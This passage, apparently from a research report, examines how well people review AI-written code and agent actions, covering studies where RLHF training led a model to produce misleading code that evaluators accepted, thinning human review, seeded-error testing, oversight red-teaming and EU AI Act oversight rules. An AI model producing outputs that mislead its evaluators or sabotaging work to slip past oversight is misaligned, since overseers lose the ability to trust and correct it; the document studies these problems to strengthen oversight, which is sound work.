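The students accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs before the model had this training and 47.9% after it. They were no less careful afterwards, as they took slightly longer over each program (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the wrong programs had become harder to read, and they often passed every test the students wrote. In one case, the trained model's program looked correct and the original model's didn't, although the trained model's passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original's passed 58.3%.

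Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later questioned whether ordinary training would have this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they examined the code behind the experiments. In the other half of the study, where the model answered questions about long stories, the software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer. The program that rewarded the answers had no access to the stories, so training could make the model's answers more convincing but not more accurate.

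When Chandna and colleagues gave both programs the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign that the model was learning to mislead. In the programming test, about 30% of the problem descriptions were cut off. A tight length limit may also have encouraged the dense code that students found hard to read.

Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the part with human evaluators. Wen told them that the stories were left out by design, because human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the full text either. They also accept that rewarding approval gives a model an incentive to mislead.

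The dispute is about how the misleading outputs arose, and nobody has shown that the students judged them well. A reviewer who always runs the same two or three simple tests therefore risks missing errors from any model whose training rewarded passing tests like those. But the 2024 figures are a poor guide to how often today's models produce misleading outputs.

### How well the experiments represent professional review

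Some features of these experiments make reviewers look better at catching errors than they would be at work. Two-thirds of the tasks in Dissanayake and colleagues' study had a defect, so volunteers who saw their first results had good reason to be suspicious. Wolfe's result suggests that reviewers would catch a smaller share of the errors at a company where 2% of changes are wrong.

People may also try harder when someone is watching. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) observed experienced developers as they reviewed real changes. Only one thought being observed might have made the review more thorough, but people aren't always aware of such effects.

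Other features of experiments make reviewers look worse than they would at work. An error in an experiment harms nobody, and one volunteer in Dissanayake and colleagues' study admitted making less effort because the tasks "felt low stakes". At work, professionals often know the project, can ask the author what a change is for, and can return to a difficult change the next day. Wen's evaluators had three minutes to answer a question about a story of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which is too little time to read the story properly.

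Many experiments on code review also use students. The earlier ones listed in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) include one with 18 students and another with 183, though 57 of the 85 participants in a third were practitioners. Experience clearly helps, but not in every way. A code author's seniority affected how Butler's professional engineers judged the quality of code, but an earlier study found no such effect among university students. Butler and colleagues suggest that people who work in a hierarchy learn to use rank as a sign of skill.

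Professionals also miss planted errors in work much like their own. Some of the Microsoft engineers left no comments on code that contained bugs, so the researchers began to require at least one comment. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They overlooked missing information about as often as false statements.

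## What happens to review when AI output outgrows the reviewers

At work, the number of AI outputs to check can keep rising while the number of reviewers barely changes, whereas a volunteer in an experiment gets a fixed number to check. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. A team with more output than its reviewers can handle can find more reviewers, spend less effort checking each change, or let some changes through without human review.

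### What one company's records show

The software company that He and colleagues studied did all three. In June 2025 it set its target of doubling output, and it put no limit on spending for AI tools. The study covered 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of new pull requests as created by AI.

As each reviewer's load doubled, the share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by automated tools rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

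These percentages hide an increase in the total amount of human review. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the percentages apply to the same two periods, the changes break down roughly like this:

| **What a person did** | **Early 2025** | **April 2026** |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the change and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without a comment (a *silent approval*) | 50 | 146 |
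| Left no review | 11 | 99 |

Reviews with comments rose by two-thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers, which rose by half. The median reviewer commented on about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Most of the extra work was therefore either approved without comment or not reviewed by a person.

Careful review didn't get faster. Among changes that received comments, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to merging in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the surge. For all changes, the same threshold peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell because more of them skipped careful review.

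Reviewers don't seem to have given AI-written code less attention than other code. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-created were about as likely as the others to get a human review, and they drew about 9% more human comments. This suggests that reviewers were short of time rather than more trusting of AI-written code.

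### Whether thinner review did harm

He and colleagues saw no sign that weaker review had let many more obvious faults through. Such faults would have led developers to undo or repair more changes soon afterwards, and neither the share of reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) nor the follow-up fixes suggested that this had happened. Authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week of an AI-created change than after other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general, without spending a larger part of their time on repairs.

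This is good evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but it can't rule out slower harm. The steepest rise in AI-created changes came after November 2025, so much of the code was less than six months old when the study ended. The measures also leave out service failures and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain.

The share of changes that a team reverts can fall even as the number of reverts rises. If a team makes three times as many changes and reverts twice as many, the share falls by a third. At April 2026 usage levels, He and colleagues estimate, AI raised each developer's reverts to 1.4 times the earlier number and total changes to 1.8 times.

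Bug fixes grew faster, to 2.6 times their earlier level. Some may have repaired old faults that nobody had had time for, and others faults in the new AI-written code. The researchers couldn't tell these apart without the company's records of reported problems. AI tools also give changes more regular titles, which makes bug fixes easier to identify, but this doesn't explain the whole increase.

### Review in open-source projects

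Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. Bodkin and colleagues, who propose auditing whether people understand the AI-written work they accept, examined code review in prominent AI projects. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026, using 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter.

In both periods, someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes with no detectable AI use. The rate for changes with detectable AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor.

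Review was much rarer for 42 accounts that submitted hundreds of changes in a quarter. Their review rate was about 50% in early 2024 and later dropped below 30%. In a fixed set of active projects, it dropped to about 40%. The researchers chose these accounts by volume, so some of the changes may not have been AI-written.

By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. But the median regular contributor was submitting about 2.8 times as much code, which would reduce the rate to about 35% if the number of comments stayed the same. Reviewers may therefore have been writing roughly as many comments as before, spread over far more code.

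*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects. About 61% had no recorded review, another 23% had reviews only from AI systems, and only 16% had any visible human participation. In projects that had both kinds of pull request, people took part in 30.1% of the agent-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones, which suggests that the low participation is not specific to AI-written code.

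About 26% of human comments on agent-written changes contained instructions to an AI, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with less than 2% on human-written changes. Someone who writes such an instruction may have read the code closely or only seen the failed check.

Duma and colleagues count a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if somebody read every line and then clicked "approve". By that rule, the human review rate at He's company would be 21% instead of 68%. Duma and colleagues also count "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review, though such a comment doesn't prove that anyone reviewed the code carefully.

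### Are reviewers becoming less strict?

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of agent-written changes merged without any human review fell from more than 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written changes. Projects seem to have often accepted agents' work unchecked at first, then started reviewing most of it. Another study of agent-written changes seems to point in the opposite direction.

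Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written changes. These reviewers approved 28% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects did not rise.

Both findings can be true, because more changes may get some human review while each reviewer becomes easier to satisfy. Yu and colleagues think habit best explains the rise in approval rates, partly because the reviewers whose rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, since reviewers would find fewer faults. The agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues did not directly measure whether the agents' code improved.

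The results also depend on who counts as a reviewer. In Agarwal's data, the developer who set the agent to work was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written changes. Agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author.

### Much more code, slightly more software

If people limit how much AI-written code a team can use, finished software should grow more slowly than code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested this with data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The combined effect of autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents was:

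| **Measure** | **Level compared with no AI tools** |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes for each other, with an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25. If both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, the output of one stage is:

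output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while human effort stays at 1 raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%, because output still depends on the same people's work.

Review could be one of these human limits, but the study doesn't show how much of the gap it causes. The largest drop, from 17.3 times the lines to 2.8 times the commits, comes before a pull request reaches a reviewer. Part of that drop may reflect longer code for the same job. After review, people still have to test the product and decide when to release it, and they may put more changes into each release.

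How much people use new software is another limit, and faster review wouldn't change it. Demirer and colleagues found that several app stores have had more new apps since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

### Careful with code, careless with actions

A review of finished code can miss what an agent did while writing it. Suppose an agent correcting the refund function asks to read a file of members' bank details and is allowed to. A reviewer who checks all four lines of the final change won't learn that the agent read the file.

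*From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers on how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review. Of the 97 who reviewed code less carefully, 65 (67%) did the same, and chance could easily explain the difference.

Respondents were least cautious about letting agents use the internet or connected tools, which 36% often approved without close review. The figure was 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the types of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files.

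Among respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how long and how often people had used agents.

These are self-reports, and a quick approval can be reasonable if the agent has no access to anything valuable. About half the respondents restricted what their agents could reach. The survey also cites records from millions of Claude Code sessions. Experienced users allowed automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often, so some people may be replacing approvals with supervision.

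### Do people lose the skill to review?

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more an automated system can do, the less its operators practise the work and the less they know about the current situation. They are then least prepared when the system fails, which is when their help matters most. For example, a programmer who works on billing code every week knows the rules for refunds, but after a year of approving an agent's versions, they may have to relearn those rules when the totals are wrong.

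In 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran randomised experiments in which developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Bodkin and colleagues quote the main result, that AI use impaired conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging without a significant average gain in efficiency. Shen told Scientific American that people should use AI to deepen their cognitive effort, not to avoid it.

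Reviewers need those skills, so a developer who learns a library mainly through AI may be poorly prepared to review code that uses it. But the experiments studied people learning something new, so they don't show that experienced reviewers lose skills they already have, which was Bainbridge's main concern.

Mitchell and colleagues make the broader claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than people can follow, and it keeps asking for permission. People get tired of answering and start to approve without thinking. They also get less practice at the underlying task, so they become worse at recognising a bad action.

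Training could then make the problem worse. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and train later versions to get more approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, this training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Wen and colleagues studied a similar problem, but here the approvals would come from ordinary use.

People may adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results, but adapting to agents is harder. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine gives people a document to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while its plan is already running. Frequent users of AI agents did no better than others in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, so practice alone may not be enough. Finding out whether reviewers get worse would require measuring the same people repeatedly over months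 or years.

### The case for delegating routine checks

Some developers think automated review improves human review. Agarwal and colleagues used AI models to analyse 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review, then built a theory of how agents affect it. In the optimistic accounts, software checks for style problems and common mistakes, so people have more time to consider whether the design makes sense and the change does what the business needs.

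This worked well in the Swedish breast-screening trial, but a radiologist still looked at every mammogram, whereas nearly a third of the changes at He's company had no human review. The time that automation saved at the company didn't obviously go into closer reading, because the median reviewer commented on no more changes than before. Reviewers may have reserved their comments for the most important changes, but it's impossible to tell from the company's overall figures.

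Even Mitchell and colleagues recommend automating checks that require no judgement, so the disagreement is about which checks those are. A program can check whether code follows the company's formatting rules, but someone has to decide whether refunds should reduce a member's total before a program can test it.

Delegation can also remove the practice that good reviewers need. Several sources in Agarwal's collection warn that people who look only at the overall design stop learning how the code behaves, and eventually can't judge the design well either. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the reviewers' expertise, the quality of the automated review and how a team organises the work. Their sources are opinions, some from companies that sell review tools, so the theory describes what might happen but not how often.

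### Signs of superficial review

A team can look for warning signs in its own records. It should compare each reviewer's recent reviews with their earlier ones, because reviewers have different styles. *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, a 2026 study of reviewer habituation, notes that some focus on naming and others on tests or documentation.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may change their behaviour to improve the numbers. If managers reward comments, reviewers can write pointless ones. Each sign below also has an innocent explanation, so it is a reason to look more closely at the reviews before blaming anyone:

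| **Sign** | **Innocent explanation** |
|---|---|
| A reviewer approves a growing share of changes | The agent's code has improved |
| Comments become rarer or shorter | Automated checks have already removed the simple faults, or people discuss changes in meetings |
| Reviews take no longer when changes become more complex | The author now supplies better tests and explanations |
| A reviewer approves a large change within a minute | They read it earlier, before opening the approval page |
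| A reviewer approves 50 changes in a row | All 50 were correct, which has a 36% chance of happening if 2% of changes are wrong |
| Changes wait longer and then get silent approvals | The reviewer has a backlog but still reads each change carefully |
| Most comments are instructions to an agent | The reviewer found the faults and asked the agent to fix them |
| Reviewers stop asking for evidence on risky changes | Authors have learned to attach it in advance |
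| Only the person who set the agent to work reviews its code | The project has one maintainer, who reads everything |
| People approve agents' actions almost automatically | The agent works in an isolated copy with no access to live systems or private data |

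## Testing and supporting the reviewers

A reviewer who approves 50 changes in a row may be careless or may have received 50 correct ones. Review records can't show which it is, because the team doesn't know how many errors the changes contained. To find out, a team can add known errors, called *seeded errors*, to the work and count how many its reviewers catch.

### How airports do it

Airports have tested their baggage screeners this way for more than two decades. In *threat image projection*, software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener flags the bag or lets it through, the display reveals the artificial threat. Over many months, the airport learns how often its screeners catch threats under ordinary working conditions. Screeners also see threats more often than they otherwise would, which may help because people miss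 a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

Unlike a projected gun, which exists only on the screen, a seeded code error is real code that someone has to remove. If a reviewer approved it and it went live, it would give members wrong totals.

### Choosing errors and keeping them contained

Good seeded errors are copies of the team's past mistakes, especially ones that reviewers missed. A team that once released the faulty refund function could put the same fault into a new change. Each error should break a written requirement, and a second person should confirm that it does. It should also pass the automatic tests, or the exercise will measure the tests instead of the reviewers.

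The result of a test with seeded errors depends largely on the mix of errors. Dissanayake and colleagues' volunteers usually resolved the refund defect but almost never the defect in merging classes, so a team that seeded only errors like the refund defect would think its reviewers were excellent. A better method is to sort past errors by type and difficulty, draw some at random from each group, and keep the same mix from one test to the next. Some of the seeded errors should be omissions, such as a missing permission check.

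A seeded error is safest in a copy of the project that nobody can release from. If using a copy would reveal the test to reviewers, the team can put the error in its ordinary project and set the software to block the merging of any change on a confidential list. Someone who doesn't review code should keep the list and first test the block with a harmless change. The team should tell the reviewer about the error as soon as the reviewer has made a decision, so that nobody builds on it.

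Reviewers should know that the team plants errors for them to find, but not when. In 2021, Linux developers banned the University of Minnesota from contributing after its researchers sent them deliberately flawed changes without telling them. The developers also rechecked the university's earlier contributions.

Bodkin and colleagues describe a version for AI companies, which Chan and co-authors call *oversight red-teaming*. A company directs an AI system to subvert the company's own research, for example by sabotaging an experiment, and checks whether its usual oversight catches it. Bodkin and colleagues note that this mainly tests automated oversight, not whether the people involved understand the work.

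### What 12 out of 20 means

The team should count a seeded error as caught only if the reviewer identified it, not if the reviewer rejected the change for another reason, such as untidy variable names. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 seeded errors, the detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%.

Even an interval this wide can be enough to decide whether to review changes. In the billing example, 2% of changes contain a $10,000 error and a review costs $60. A review is worth $72 if the detection rate is 36% and $162 if it is 81%, so it pays for itself anywhere in the interval. If only 1% of changes are wrong, a review is worth between $36 and $81, which may not cover its cost, so the team needs more evidence.

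Reducing the uncertainty in the reviewers' catch rate to 10 percentage points either way takes about 92 seeded errors, or nearly two years at one a week. Small samples also make improvements hard to detect. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 errors in spring and 16 of 20 in autumn, a gap at least that large would appear about 30% of the time even if their underlying catch rate had not changed. Ranking individual reviewers after four or five errors each would be mostly guesswork.

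The team can also use the detection rate to estimate how many real errors reviewers missed. If reviewers catch 60% of real errors and found 30, there were about 50 in total, and they missed about 20. Across the full interval for the detection rate, the estimate ranges from 7 to 53 missed errors. This assumes that the seeded errors were as hard to find as the real ones. The team can't fully check that assumption, because it can only seed copies of errors that somebody eventually found.

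### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

A team can also estimate missed errors without seeding any, by having two people review the same work separately. Suppose Maria finds 12 defects, Tom finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. Tom found 6 of Maria's 12, which suggests that he finds about half of all defects. Since he found 10 altogether, the total is probably about 20:

estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

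Maria and Tom found 16 different defects between them, 6 of which were on both lists, so about 4 remain unseen. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. If only 5 defects had been on both lists, the estimate would have been 7 unseen defects.

The formula assumes that Tom is as likely to find a defect Maria missed as one she found. In practice, both reviewers tend to find the obvious defects and miss the subtle ones. If the work also contained 10 defects that neither of them would recognise, their lists and the estimate would stay the same, but 14 defects would remain instead of 4.

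This can make the estimate badly wrong. Of the 55 wrong code changes in the study by Shen and colleagues, Claude Opus at medium effort caught 29 and Claude Haiku at high effort caught 27. Both models caught 22 of the same changes, so together they found 34. The formula gives a total of about 36, so a team that didn't know the true total would have concluded that about 2 were left, when there were actually 21.

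The estimate can also be too high. If Maria focuses on security and Tom on billing rules, their lists will barely overlap even if they have found nearly everything. When both look for the same kinds of defect, the estimate is best treated as a minimum.

### What a remedy has to achieve

In the billing example, raising the detection rate by one percentage point is worth $2 per review (0.02 × 0.01 × $10,000). A remedy that adds $10 to the cost of a review is worthwhile only if it raises the detection rate by more than 5 points. A full second review costs $60 and, if the two reviewers' errors are independent, raises the detection rate from 40% to 64%, which is worth only $48.

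Few teams can measure such gains themselves. Reliably detecting a rise from 40% to 45% would take roughly 1,500 seeded errors with the remedy and another 1,500 without it, so most have to rely on published experiments, many of which studied other kinds of work.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A *cognitive forcing function* is a design that makes people think before they can accept a suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of these designs in an online experiment and analysed the results from 199 participants. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions but misidentified the main source of carbohydrate in a quarter of the meals.

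Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. With the forcing designs, they had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. These are the results for picking out the right ingredient:

| | **No AI** | **AI with explanation** | **AI with forcing** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct on all meals** | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| **Correct when the AI was wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
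| **Followed the AI when it was wrong** | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped people resist wrong suggestions, although they still did much worse on the meals where the AI was wrong than people without AI did. It didn't improve their overall results. Judging by the averages, people with forcing were right about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. This gap may be due to chance, but if it is real, forcing would lower overall accuracy with an AI that is right 95% of the time, and would be worthwhile only where following a wrong suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

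The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, so forcing may be least effective for the reviewers who most need it.

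Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing methods did not reduce the AI's influence on judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested whether people would think harder if they saw only part of an explanation. In two experiments, with 264 and 210 participants, partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

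The choice of question matters too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for a writing task. Before they saw the draft, some answered questions about what the plan assumed, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, and they didn't add to mental effort. Doing both may have been no better than doing neither. In separate interviews with 12 people, participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so a team that chose its method by asking reviewers might pick the less effective one.

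Nobody in these experiments reviewed code, but code reviewers can easily try deciding first. Writing down the expected total before opening the diff, as in the first step of the billing review, probably takes a minute or two.

### Checklists, limits, rotation and accountability

Checklists work best when their items are specific. For example, "test a charge and an equal refund" is more useful than "check edge cases". In a 1995 experiment by Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili, graduate students inspected software requirements for faults. Those with a general checklist found no more faults than those without one, but students who each had a procedure for finding particular kinds of fault found more. However, someone has to write such procedures and keep them up to date.

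The evidence for limiting the size of a change and the length of a review session is weaker. A 2006 study of 2,500 code reviews at Cisco led SmartBear to recommend reviewing at most 200 to 400 lines at a time, for no more than 60 to 90 minutes. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so the study couldn't measure what share of them reviewers found, and SmartBear sells code review tools. A size limit would also change little at the company that He and colleagues studied, where the typical change was 61 lines. A limit on session length might matter more there, because each reviewer's load had doubled. Reviewers who have other work to do would lose little time by stopping, but the limit won't clear a backlog.

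Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people between tasks and training them to recognise their own fatigue. They base these recommendations on research on attention and don't test them on people who oversee AI agents. The case for rotation is stronger for supervisors watching a live system, because their attention declines over time. Airports, for example, commonly limit screeners to about 20 minutes of continuous viewing. Rotating code reviewers takes extra time because each new reviewer has to learn the project.

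Accountability can make people check more. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias. In a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people made fewer automation-bias errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance, but not when they had to answer for their speed. A company that judges reviewers by speed is therefore unlikely to get this benefit. Accountability also takes time, and reviewers who fear blame may reject good work to protect themselves.

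Telling reviewers about the errors they missed is promising but not well tested. Dissanayake and colleagues' volunteers did better after seeing their results, though the study had no comparison group. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short periods of searching with many targets and full feedback reduced misses when targets later became rare. This practice seems to have worked by making people more willing to report a target, which also increases false alarms. Seeded errors can provide the extra targets and the feedback, but each one uses up a review.

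### Comprehension audits

A reviewer can catch a seeded error and still not understand the rest of the system. Bodkin and colleagues proposed a test of understanding in October 2026, designed for companies that use AI to develop new AI systems. In a *comprehension audit*, an independent auditor finds out whether the people responsible for a piece of work can explain it:

1. The auditor selects a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. The choice may be random or based on warning signs, such as a drop in human review.
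2. The auditor studies the code, results and records without telling the people responsible, then calls a meeting at short notice.
3. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, the contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or answer questions.
4. The auditor grades their understanding. Nobody has to know everything, but at least one person must understand each important part.
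5. If they fail, they pause the work and any release that depends on it until they can show that they understand it. After repeated failures, the company suspends the unit's authority to release anything and withdraws the affected releases.

In the billing example, an auditor might ask what total a member has after a full refund. Someone who approved the function without understanding it would have to work out the answer during the meeting. The standard doesn't require contributors to explain what nobody in the field can, which may include why a neural network behaves as it does.

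The rarer failures are, the more audits it takes to find one. If contributors would fail on 25% of contributions, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on only 5%, 17 audits have a 58% chance, and it takes 90 to reach 99%.

Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot of 22 audits. They estimate it would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of company staff time, not counting training the auditors and giving them access. That is about 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours per audit, which is far too much for a routine code change but may be reasonable for a system whose failure could do serious harm.

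People could try to game an audit by studying the work just before the meeting or by secretly using AI to answer. Short notice makes cramming harder, and auditors can ask unexpected follow-up questions and look for records showing that someone understood the work when they approved it. Bodkin and colleagues also want companies to promise that failing won't affect anyone's performance review, so people have less reason to hide what they don't know. Auditors may have a reason to be lenient, since a company could stop paying them or giving them access.

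Nobody has tried these audits yet. If a pilot found no gaps, that could mean that the staff understood their work or that the auditors couldn't detect a lack of understanding. A pilot could help separate these explanations by including people known not to understand the work, such as a few volunteers who have read only a summary of it, and checking whether the auditors fail them.

Even a reliable audit wouldn't show that the work is right, because the grading rules address errors of scientific judgement through recommendations and don't count them as failures of understanding. For example, a programmer who believes that refunds shouldn't reduce a total could explain the faulty function perfectly.

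### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to monitor, override and stop high-risk AI systems, which include some used in hiring, credit scoring and education. An ordinary billing function or a ban from a game is unlikely to count as high-risk. According to the European Commission's current text, the provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, with measures that suit its risks, autonomy and setting. The people who oversee it must also be able to understand what it can and can't do.

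*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the system, not just be present. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority to act.

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from August 2, 2028 to those that are part of certain regulated products. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The amendment also moves robots and other machinery largely under separate machinery law, which the Commission must update with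 matching requirements by August 2028.

A stricter rule covers *remote biometric identification*, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The Act's introduction, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two to be the person operating the system. Countries or the EU can waive the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

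The second check adds little if the same blurred photograph misleads both people, and a similar problem can arise when two people review a cheating report. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how much the second check adds.

### Can oversight rules make a bad system look safe?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 such policies from around the world and argued that they can do harm. Most research suggests that people can't reliably provide the required oversight, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify outputs. The policies still reassure the public, so governments can adopt flawed systems and blame the human overseers when something goes wrong.

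Green gives the example of a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed the investigators, saying "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". Yet Green reports that the chief had put the system's error rate at 96%. At that rate, only 4 of every 100 matches would be right. Investigators who confirmed all 4 and caught 90% of the false matches would still confirm about 10 false ones, so roughly 7 in 10 confirmed matches would be wrong. If a second, equally accurate investigator with independent errors checked the confirmed matches, about one false match would still remain for every four correct ones. Green concludes that if a government can't trust a system without frequent human corrections, it should improve the system or stop using it.

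One reply is that organisations can be required to prove that their oversight works. *Keeping an Eye on AI* defines effective oversight as oversight that makes harm rarer and less severe, and a checklist can't establish that it does. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with empirical tests. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that the system has a stop button and that staff have heard of automation bias. In an empirical test, staff would oversee the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed errors, intervened when necessary and overrode the right outputs.

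Empirical tests are much more informative, but they require time and expertise, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. It is unclear how often to repeat them when the AI system or the staff changes. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and running an empirical test if the result is unclear. For some requirements, an empirical test would be hard to design. Researchers can plant a false face match, but people disagree about what makes a hiring recommendation unfair, so there may be no agreed answer to test against. Someone also has to decide what detection rate is good enough, and Article 14 doesn't specify one.

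Green also wants agencies to test an algorithm before they adopt it, first in experiments with members of the public and then with the professionals who would use it, and to keep monitoring afterwards. But he argues that even perfect oversight couldn't justify a system that violates people's rights when it works as intended, and that good test results would make such a system harder to oppose. He would therefore require an agency to first justify using the algorithm at all, publish that justification with its evidence on oversight, and wait for approval from the public or an elected body.
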